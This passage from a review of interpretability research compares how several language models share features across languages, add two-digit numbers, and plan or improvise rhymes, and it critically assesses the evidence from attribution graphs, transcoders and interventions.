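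Arora and colleagues found no neuron for "antonym" in general, although they had found one for "say a capital" in the Dallas task. The antonym operation may be spread over many neurons, or attention may carry it out, as it seems to in Haiku. The researchers also found no single neuron that controls the output language, although one neuron in the last layer received about 24% of the attribution on the Hindi prompts and none on the rest.

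Some of the labels are doubtful, as they were in the Dallas task. One of the strongest "cold" neurons, for example, has a description about tokens that come before lists. The search still shows that Llama separates concept from language, and it covers far more prompts than Lindsey and colleagues traced in Haiku. But it provides less causal evidence because it relies mainly on attribution scores rather than swaps.

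### How sharing varies with depth and training data

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, which let them vary the training data. They trained four 12-layer models, each with about 178 million parameters, on text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other languages split the rest evenly. They trained a CLT for each model and drew graphs with circuit-tracer.

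Their measure of sharing is the entropy of each feature's activity across the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the proportion of the text sequences activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$. They rescale it so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In all four models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. A fifth model, trained on equal parts of the four other languages and no English, produced the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't require English or any dominant language.

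Llama 3.2 1B's score also rose in the middle layers, but it jumped in the last layer, possibly because of how the CLT was trained. The curve did not appear in 4-layer models trained on simple children's stories. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a minimum size to show the curve, but training on the stories may also have contributed to its absence.

Other methods give broadly similar results. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B and found that features common to at least nine of them were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Suppressing the features common to all 15 made the model worse at predicting text in every language by a similar amount.

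Models tend to process related languages more similarly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified the features that best detect toxic text in each language and found the most overlap among European languages. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced one task in several languages in Gemma 2 2B. The model used similar components each time, but the signals between them differed enough for the circuits to cluster by language. Circuits for languages with similar grammar or ancestry were closer together.

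### Model size and model family

*Qwen-Scope* comes closest to repeating Anthropic's comparison of two model sizes, because it also divides the number of features two languages share by the number that either uses. The overlap was somewhat stronger and more stable in Qwen3 8B than in Qwen3 1.7B. The direction matches Anthropic's result, but the comparison covers only toxicity features, and the difference seems much smaller than a doubling.

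*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that feature overlap between texts with the same meaning was well above a random baseline in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same broad pattern, with a peak in the middle of the network. So the pattern doesn't require a large model, though the amount of sharing could still grow with size.

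The biggest differences are between model families. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared which SAE features were active on the same problems in six languages. It also tried a second type of SAE, designed to find features that languages share:

| Model family | Features shared, ordinary SAE | Features shared, second SAE |
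|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 87–96% | unchanged |
| Qwen | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% with depth | 16–69% |
| Phi (from Microsoft) | 1–17% | 9–39% |
| Llama | 4–6% | slightly higher |

Qwen3 1.7B and 4B followed nearly the same curve, while the curves for similarly sized models from different families were far apart. The paper concludes that architecture probably matters more than scale. "Model family" is a safer term than "architecture" because these families also differ in training data.

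Even that conclusion depends on the SAE, since changing it raised the figures for Qwen and Phi without any change to the models. The 4–6% for Llama is also hard to reconcile with the other Llama results, unless the ordinary SAE split shared concepts into a separate feature for each language. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how much these models share across languages.

### Whether English is favoured

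Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku's middle layers are multilingual but that its default output is English. The shared "say large" features often directly promote the English words "large" and "big", while other languages depend more on features specific to them. The Gemma result is consistent with this because the model switched to English when Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Spanish features without adding any English ones. But the suppressed group included features for non-English text in general, which may have made English the only easy alternative.

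In the models that Harrasse and colleagues studied, each language has a few late-layer features that are active on at least half of that language's tokens. The dominant training language has fewer of these features than other languages do, as one would expect if the model needs little prompting to produce that language. Zeroing one language's features and adding another's made words in the new language much more likely. Getting exactly the right word usually took further changes or a search over strengths, so the swap was less clean than the one in Haiku.

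Harrasse and colleagues also report that features specific to other languages overlap with English-specific ones by about 77% in the model with the least English and 84% in the one with the most. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which requires at least half of the sequences that activate a language-specific feature to be in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly in half between them.

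There is better evidence that too much English training data weakens circuits in other languages. Given 'The opposite of "men" is "', the models either answer "women" or copy "men". In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most other languages. The group appeared once the English share fell to 50%. Adding it to the 90% model while suppressing the copying features produced the correct Arabic answer, although the researchers tried a range of intervention strengths to find one that worked.

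Arabic remained weaker even with equal amounts of training text, partly because of tokenisation. The tokeniser split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English. Of the Arabic tokens, 89% had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. The early layers must reassemble these fragments before the shared features can respond to the word, and the signal that reaches those features is weaker.

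## Two-digit addition

There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can test a proposed addition mechanism on every one. That makes level 4 evidence easier to get for addition than for state capitals or antonyms. Interpretability research before the Haiku study had also produced two explanations of addition that look quite different from each other and from Anthropic's.

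### Haiku's two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum from the rough size of the two numbers. The other uses only the last digits. Its main feature represents adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. A person working on paper would instead add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

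The two paths together select 95, though neither is enough alone. Suppose the first path places the sum from 88 to 97. Those are ten consecutive numbers, so exactly one ends in 5. The estimate can be off by a few and the answer will still be right. It also already includes the carried 1, so carrying doesn't need a separate step.

To work out what a feature does in addition, the researchers drew operand plots. They ran the model on all 10,000 problems, recorded how active the feature was on each, and displayed the results as a 100 by 100 grid with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. Problems with the same sum lie on a diagonal, so different kinds of feature make different shapes:

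| Feature responds to | Shape on the grid | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | ten parallel lines along one axis | 1,000 |
| Sum is from 88 to 97 | one broad diagonal band | 935 |
| Sum ends in 5 | thin diagonals, ten apart | 1,000 |
| One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | separate dots in a regular pattern | 200 |

Ameisen and colleagues at first confused the two types in the last two rows. Both are active on 36 + 59 and promote a final 5, but they look nothing alike on the grid.

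Ameisen and colleagues also traced addition in their small 18-layer research model and found similar features, so the finding never depended on Haiku alone.

### All 10,000 problems in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the full set of problems and looked for individual neurons that behave like Haiku's features. They scored the neurons as in their antonym experiment, but for properties such as a sum ending in 3.

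| Property of the sum | Their verdict | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | replicated | at least one neuron above 0.9 for each of the ten digits |
| Tens digit | replicated | many neurons, with noisier patterns |
| Remainder after division by a number other than 10 | new | one neuron for odd and even sums, one for multiples of 5 |

None of the results in their table counts as a failure. But the table has no row for lookup features such as "6 plus 9", which are central to Haiku's second path. The experiment shows that Llama has neurons for the result of the lookup, but not whether it has neurons for the lookup itself.

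Calling the tens-digit result "replicated" also overstates the match. Arora and colleagues think these neurons may be approximating the whole sum, which would make them closer to Haiku's estimate of the sum's size than to a true tens digit.

The search for other remainders checked the method. Neurons that detect multiples of 3 would be of little use in base-10 addition, so finding many of them would have suggested that the scores reflected noise. The scores for 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, stayed near chance, between 0.4 and 0.6. The only clear exceptions were 2 and 5, which divide 10.

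This is level 2 evidence with unusually broad coverage, but it rests only on attribution scores. Arora and colleagues did not remove or alter any neurons to confirm the scores.

They also point out that Nikankin and colleagues (2025) had already found the same kinds of features in neurons. Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models add using many small heuristics rather than a single procedure. One neuron favours answers in a certain range, another favours answers with a certain ending, and the correct answer gets the most support overall. Haiku's two paths fit this description fairly well, since one estimates a rough range and the other computes the final digit.

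### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more geometric account. They argue that models arrange numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and add them by rotating around it. Seen from the end, a helix is a circle. If one full turn takes $T$ steps, the number $n$ sits at the angle

$$\theta_T(n) = \frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

and the angle of a sum is the sum of the angles:

$$\theta_T(a) + \theta_T(b) = \theta_T(a+b)$$

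On a circle with a period of 10, 36 is at 216 degrees, after three full turns, and 59 is at 324 degrees, after five. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of every number that ends in 5. On a circle with a period of 100, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

The first circle is still useful because neighbouring numbers on the second are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with a period of 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, and on one with a period of 2, odd and even numbers are on opposite sides. A model can therefore get the rough size of the sum from the long periods and its last digit from the short ones. Haiku splits the calculation in the same way, but here the split is described in terms of angles.

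*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already found signs of such circles. It split each layer's contribution to the answer into periodic components, and periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The MLP layers also contributed strong long-period components, which the attention layers lacked. The same short periods appeared when the problems were worded differently.

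### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

The rotation account does little to identify which parts of the model do the rotating. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found some of these parts in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, after first asking how the model works out what month is six months after August.

When calculating with months, Llama adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Llama also represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't do the calculation by rotating around this circle with a period of 12.

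To find where this happens, Feucht and colleagues used a form of activation patching called distributed alignment search. It trains a small set of directions in the residual stream so that copying only those directions from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, if the directions hold the starting month, copying them from a prompt about October into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked over 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but the result of the calculation could now be copied. Plain addition followed a similar pattern.

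The researchers then copied results between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, copying from months to addition gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases and never produced the name of a month.

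To explain the wrong answer 114, Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds when it works with months, because the sums are always small. We would also expect this mistake from the circles, since all the periods the team found divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle.

The experiment also shows that there can be a correct computation to trace even when the model's answer is wrong. Llama gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying the result into an addition problem revealed the correct sum (here, 10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of interventions on such questions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

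Feucht and colleagues looked in layer 18 for neurons that write mainly to the directions holding the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the MLP lowered accuracy to 86%.

Each of the 28 neurons fires periodically as the sum increases. They fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster writes to a circle with the same period.

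The structure of a neuron helps explain how it can contribute to a rotation. To get the cosine of a sum of two angles, the model has to multiply:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Each neuron in a Llama MLP multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. In questions about hours, one neuron has a reading that responds when the starting time is a multiple of five and another that responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neurons in its cluster write vectors of different lengths and directions on the circle, and these vectors add up to one that points at the right answer, although the neuron considered alone looks just like a heuristic or an entry in a lookup table.

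For most purposes, heuristics and rotation seem to be the same mechanism at two levels. Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe what many neurons do together.

Two of the 28 neurons form the cluster with a period of 2, one active for odd sums and the other for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. The model still had the approximate size of the sum but was less certain about its last digit, as one would expect if it computes the two on partly separate paths, as Haiku does.

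In the plain addition task, both readings of every neuron respond to both numbers, which is messier than the formula above. Steering the model by moving its activity around the circles shifted the answers as predicted, even on tasks the researchers hadn't used to find the circles. But this required a scaling factor of 10, which suggests to them that these directions alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. The 9 points lost when only the 28 neurons remained came mostly from problems with two large numbers, so the search probably missed some neurons with long periods.

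### Comparing the two Llama studies

The two Llama studies are reasonably consistent with each other. All the last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list are in layers 19 to 31, directly after layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the sum. This makes sense if layer 18 computes the sum as a set of angles and later layers convert the angles into digits.

The two studies differ on odd and even sums. Arora and colleagues found only one neuron for these, in layer 21, and did not find the pair in layer 18. One possible reason is that one group used the Instruct version of the model and the other used the base version. Another is that Arora and colleagues again traced from the five highest logits added together. If those five include both odd and even candidates, a neuron that raises one kind and lowers the other could seem to contribute very little.

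Feucht and colleagues' evidence is the stronger of the two because it is causal and covers the whole range of problems. It reaches level 4 for a mechanism that does the same job as Haiku's, but they warn against assuming that other models use this mechanism.

### How transcoders turn circles into lookup tables

If Llama adds by rotation, Haiku might too, but Haiku's graph contains lookup features and no circles. According to Lindsey and colleagues' joint report on attribution graphs, this may be because transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of the model they approximate.

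A transcoder is trained for accuracy and sparsity, but not for keeping similar numbers close together. The last digits of two numbers can form 55 pairs if order doesn't matter. A transcoder with one feature for each pair could reproduce the result of the rotation perfectly, with just one feature active at a time. Representing positions on the circle directly would take several active features, each at exactly the right level. The pressure for sparsity therefore favours the one-feature-per-pair lookup table, which gives the right answers but doesn't show that "6 plus 8" and "6 plus 9" are next to each other.

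The graphs make this harder to notice, because each one shows only the entry its prompt uses. Researchers usually find circles by comparing many prompts.

The lookup features in Haiku's graph are therefore weak evidence that Haiku itself stores a table of digit pairs. It might store one, or it might add by rotating its activity around a circle, with the transcoder making the rotation look like a table. Both possibilities predict the same result for 36 + 59, but they predict different results if someone moves the model's activity part of the way around a circle, which is the kind of test Feucht and colleagues ran on Llama.

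### The same 28 neurons seen through transcoders

Some open transcoders preserve more of the geometry than one might expect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. The paper calls these "neuron features", and its case studies included addition and the features that track line length before a line break.

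They examined three per-layer transcoders for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, including two from LlamaScope, a public collection. They selected features using the criterion Feucht and colleagues had used for neurons, which yielded 50, 48 and 87 features in the three transcoders. These features covered the same periods as the 28 neurons. Of the 87 features in the last transcoder, 63 closely matched a neuron and had operand plots similar to that neuron's, with an average correlation of 0.78. The transcoders preserved the circles, apparently because their features reproduced the neurons that form them.

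Shabalin and Piotrowski then removed the contributions of the features in that transcoder from the model:

| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 features that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 addition features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons themselves | 23.6% |

According to the paper's main text, the neuron features were responsible for the fall in accuracy to 30.6%, but the appendix shows that this fall required removing all 87. Removing only the 63 close matches had a much smaller effect, although accuracy fell to 43.7% when the researchers subtracted twice their contribution.

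The role of the other 24 is less clear. Removing them alone made no noticeable difference, and only 10 of them were active on addition problems. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that they are artefacts of incomplete training. Yet removing them together with the 63 lowered performance by 44.6 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. One explanation is that the model has more signal than it needs, so losing some of it has little effect until too little is left. In that case, at least some of the 24 carry part of the signal, even if they are poor copies of the neurons.

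### Automatic labels for addition graphs in Gemma 2 2B

All of these causal tests used Llama 3.1 8B, and none used Qwen. The evidence on Gemma is much weaker and mostly negative. It comes from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026), an attempt to automate graph labelling.

The study used Gemma 2 2B with the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five text snippets that activate it strongly and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sorted the descriptions into named groups. This worked well for capitals, where the program found a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts.

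The researchers then ran it on about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers, and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups:

| What the group's name refers to | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number in general | 542 | 29% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |

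Typical names were "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency". The two graphs in the paper have no group for carrying, for the size of the sum or for looking up a pair of digits.

This result could mean that Gemma doesn't add the way Haiku does, that the transcoders or the graphs failed to capture the mechanism, or that the graphs contained the mechanism but the labels obscured it. The authors favour the last explanation and suggest improving the descriptions and the grouping.

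The problem is probably the descriptions. They come from ordinary text, in which a feature for numbers ending in 7 will be active mostly on things like dates. The neuron descriptions that Arora and colleagues used have the same weakness. The description of one of their best neurons for sums ending in 7 is about years ending in 7 in discussions of US presidents, and the description of one for sums in the sixties mentions Lyndon B. Johnson. If a description mentions only years, a program can't use it to identify a feature that helps with addition, however well it sorts the descriptions.

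The usual quality checks did not reveal that the feature groups failed to explain the sum. On 20 of the addition graphs, the groups were coherent enough that a language model could pick out which of ten features belonged to a group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The choice of prompts probably also made it harder to find a lookup step for last digits. Unlike Llama 3.1, which has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. The paper's graphs for 114 + 405 and 60 + 90 therefore explain only the first digits of 519 and 150. A first digit depends mainly on the size of the sum, so even if Gemma has a lookup step for last digits, there is little reason for it to appear in these graphs.

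This evidence does not prove that Gemma has Haiku's mechanism. The study did not steer the addition features to test them, and it did not compare its labels with human labels for two-digit problems. The hand-labelled Gemma graphs from Hanna and colleagues can't provide that comparison, because the only two about addition are for single-digit problems, 2 + 1 and 3 + 5.

Researchers could find out directly with operand plots, by recording when each feature already in the Gemma graphs is active across all 10,000 problems. This wouldn't require training anything new. They could also include all but the last digit of the answer in the prompt, as in "114+405=51", and trace where the 9 comes from.

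Grouping neurons by what they do on a set of related prompts might also help. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) does this using the input tokens that drive each neuron and the outputs it promotes. For addition, this would group two neurons together if they respond to the same digits and promote the same answers, even if one usually fires on dates and the other on prices.

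## Rhyming couplets traced in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3

In an addition problem, the model has to write the answer next, but in a rhyming couplet it has to write most of a line before it reaches the word that must rhyme. Researchers call it improvisation if the model ignores the rhyme until then and picks whatever word fits, and planning if it chooses a rhyming word first and writes a line that leads up to it.

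### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph had an important group of features at the newline token between the two lines. There, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features then promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

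To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it changed the likely last word only at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could not have removed a plan, but injecting "green" could in principle have worked at any token.

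The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku dropped the comparison and ended the line with "a powerful habit".

The example shows two kinds of planning. In forward planning, a model's internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words before the planned word. The "rabbit" features did both, since they made Haiku more likely to end the line with "rabbit" and to write "like a" before it.

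The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly sampled poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it would normally have written "Illuminating the peaceful night". It instead wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected, and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected. Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme.

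The 70% figure measures only how lines end, so it is evidence of forward planning. Some of the published successes show little backward planning. For example, one line about a bot named Claude became "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line leads up to "green".

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated, which is a rough guide to how often Haiku visibly makes its own plan. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half, or Haiku doesn't always plan. The 70% figure instead measures how often Haiku follows a plan that someone else supplies.

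### Why a readable future word is not yet a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn the rabbit example into a definition. Given an input of $n$ tokens, a model plans if it has a representation of some word or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

1. The representation causes the model to produce $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$. This is forward planning, and requiring $k>1$ excludes the very next token.
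2. The representation causes the model to write a context that suits $t$. This is backward planning.

A model can meet the first condition without the second. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas". This representation may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later, but it doesn't affect the word in between, "is", which would be the same for any other capital.

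Many earlier studies counted a model as planning if a probe could predict a later word from the model's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen consider this standard too loose. A probe could predict the future outputs of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though such a model doesn't need to plan.

They also tested the objection on real models, using prompts that asked for the next sentence of a children's story and required it to introduce a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the new animal less than 10% of the time, and the other models they tested switched no more often. This suggests that the activity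 at that token did little to determine which animal the model wrote, even though it could be used to predict the animal.

### "A crunchy habit" in Gemma 2 2B

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is as good as Haiku's, so they had a successful rhyme to explain.

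They looked for planning with SAEs instead of transcoders. A feature counts as a plan for "habit" only if it passes two tests:

- **Future-token encoding.** The feature must promote the future word. To check this, the researchers convert the feature's direction into logits and see whether "habit" is among the highest-scoring tokens.
- **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature early must change the path to the word. The researchers replace the residual stream $h$ at an earlier token with $h - \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, and let the model write the rest again. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the planned word must change, and the planned word must disappear.

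If a feature promotes "habit" but has an effect only just before the model writes "habit", they classify it as improvisation.

Testing every feature at every token of a 100-token prompt would take more than 40 million experiments. So for each token the model wrote, the researchers first isolated a smaller circuit that could recover at least 60% of the original prediction. They then grouped the features that promoted the same future word and suppressed the features in each group together.

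They did this for all six tokens before "habit", and no circuit passed both tests. They then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand. It had about 26,000 features. One set of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another responded to phrases about compulsion, such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final step, and suppressing them did not change the earlier words.

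Nainani and colleagues therefore think that Gemma improvised, and that cues about sound and theme combined late to select "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find improvisation in Haiku. The wording of the line also fits this explanation, because "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit.

The precursor test requires both forward and backward planning. A feature that fixed the last word without affecting the words before it would fail, so failing the test doesn't by itself rule out forward planning. The evidence against forward planning comes from the manual inspection, which is less systematic.

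The comparison also uses only one poem, which is a bigger limit. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of Haiku's poems. If Gemma planned just as often and the tools worked equally well, a single poem would still show no plan about half the time. The SAEs also came from the base version of Gemma, not the instruction-tuned one, and covered only MLP outputs. However, the same procedure found planning when this model wrote code, so it can detect planning in Gemma.

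### More poems in Gemma 2 2B

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the newline in the base version of Gemma 2 2B on several more poems. It used open CLTs to search for features whose directions promote rhyming words, but did not draw attribution graphs. This method finds features that help the model write a word, but it could miss a more abstract representation of a plan.

In the test closest to the Haiku experiment, the model received the first three lines of a poem and had to write the fourth. At the line break before the fourth line, Jacopin suppressed the features for the poem's own rhyme and injected a feature for "around". Over four poems, the model wrote 720 lines under this intervention:

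| Fourth lines, out of 720 | No intervention | "Around" injected at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with "around" | 0 | 703 |
| End in the new rhyme | 21 | 38 |
| End in the new rhyme and don't contain "around" | 17 | 0 |

The intervention was strong, but it changed the opening of the line instead of the rhyme word. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a word injected at the newline usually appeared at the end of the line.

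Jacopin also ran a test that doesn't depend on finding the right features. It used pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. Copying all the activity at the newline from one poem into the other changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The activity at the newline differed between the two poems, so it probably contained some information about the rhyme, but the model hardly used it.

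These results make it unlikely that Nainani and colleagues just happened to choose an unrepresentative poem. They also correct a claim in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), which had reported replicating Haiku's planning position in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a note added in July 2026, the effective position was actually the last token before the rhyming word, where steering can change the word directly without any planning.

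### How Qwen3 models find a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen studied far more couplets, in five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had the larger Qwen3 32B write couplets on 43 topics, so the five models were unlikely to have memorised the poems. They kept 985 of the first lines and had each of the five models write a second line. They then used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the last words of the two lines had the same vowel and final consonants.

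Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if pairs that match only in the vowel, such as "craze" and "page", also count. The smaller models failed more often. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing", while the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 14B model may have planned this rhyme, since "grows" prepares for "fruit", but "root" could also have prompted both words, so the line alone doesn't show whether the model planned it.

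For each model, the researchers drew graphs for up to 100 couplets that it had rhymed successfully, tracing back from the rhyming word. They used PLTs rather than a CLT like Haiku's. The larger models shared a circuit that does most of its work late in the second line. One of the examples is this couplet by Qwen3 14B:

> Fury burns where calm once stayed,
> Hope flickers where the shadows laid

The model starts the second line with little sign of planning. Partway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end. The heads carry the "-ayed" sound into the second line, and features for this sound stay active until the model writes "laid".

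Attribution graphs can't explain why attention heads look where they do, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this part of the circuit with interventions:

| Features changed | Where | Factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of line | early in the second line | 5 | the line ends early |
| End of line | after the completed couplet | −5 | the line continues instead of ending |
| End of line | end of the first line | −5 | rhyme accuracy falls below 20% |
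| Near end of line | early in the second line | 5 | the rhyme comes over two tokens early |
| Near end of line | throughout the second line | −5 | rhyme accuracy falls below 20% |

The accuracy figures apply to the models above 0.6B. Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers used only couplets that the model had already rhymed. Strengthening the "near end of line" features sometimes produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray", as if the model kept getting the signal to rhyme.

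Suppressing the "near end of line" features made five attention heads attend much less to the first line. The researchers then redirected only these heads' attention away from the end of the first line. This also made the models rhyme much less often, though the effect was smaller than when they suppressed the features. This is good evidence that attention to the first line is part of how the models find a rhyme. The evidence covers many couplets and doesn't depend on the graphs alone, so it reaches level 4 for this mechanism. But the mechanism differs from the one in Haiku's graph, where candidate words were ready before the second line began.

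### Steering Qwen3 towards a new rhyme

The sound features at the end of the first line could still be some kind of plan, since they are active before the second line begins. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and set features for a different rhyme, taken from another couplet, to 7 times their original values. The model then wrote a whole new second line.

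Finding the right features was hard because Qwen3 represents a rhyme in parts. For example, it has separate features for the vowel and the final "d" in "-ayed". The researchers selected features that respond mainly to short tokens that share an opening vowel or final consonant. They report that this rule selected mostly genuine rhyme features but missed a fair number.

In the 8B and 14B models, the new line matched the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or about 60% counting vowel-only rhymes. The 40% rate is a moderate success, given that the 14B model rhymes only about 60% of the time without intervention and that some of the relevant features were probably missing.

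Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning, and it meets their first condition. But the features they changed represent the sound of a word already in the poem, so changing them is a bit like replacing "stayed" with a word that has a different ending. A model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would retrieve the new sound and rhyme with it. In Haiku, the features at the newline represented "rabbit" and "habit", two specific words that had not yet appeared.

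So the steering result shows that the rhyme sound at the end of the first line controls how the second line ends, but not that Qwen3 has chosen a word in advance. Methods that don't need transcoders give similar results. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used patching and found that Qwen3 models up to 32B rely on the first line's rhyming word throughout the second line. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used steering to study the same question in other model families.

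### Whether the new line leads up to the new rhyme

In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed more than the last word. The steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines resampled with some randomness. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering affected the earlier words no more than resampling did.

But the words in a line can change without preparing for the new rhyme. Backward planning requires the altered line to suit the new rhyme better than the original line. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by removing the last word from both lines and having the model finish each one.

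Suppose the original line ends in "laid" and steering pushes the model towards a rhyme with "night". If the model planned backward, the steered line might lead up to "in the night", so it should be easier to finish with "night" than the original line. To test this, the researchers had the model fill in the missing last word of each line while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either line, so the altered words did not seem to favour it.

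They also had the model finish the lines without steering. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time with the original line and about 60% of the time with the altered one. The researchers had included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, so the figure for the original lines was bound to be high. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the original words prepared for the original rhyme.

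With the altered line, the 8B and 14B models were slightly better at finding the new rhyme and slightly worse at returning to the old one, as backward planning predicts. Hanna and Ameisen still conclude that strong backward planning is absent. This seems right for whole lines, but the test may miss weaker planning. Many lines can end in several rhymes, and a model that adjusted only its last few words in a few couplets would barely change the average.

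The test also differs from the one on Haiku, in which Lindsey and colleagues injected particular words and looked at how the line changed. Hanna and Ameisen injected sounds and measured whether the line favoured them. A particular word constrains a line more than a sound does, because "rabbit" needs a line that suits an animal, while "-ight" fits almost any subject. Nobody has published the missing-word test for Haiku, so there is no direct comparison of how much each model plans backward.

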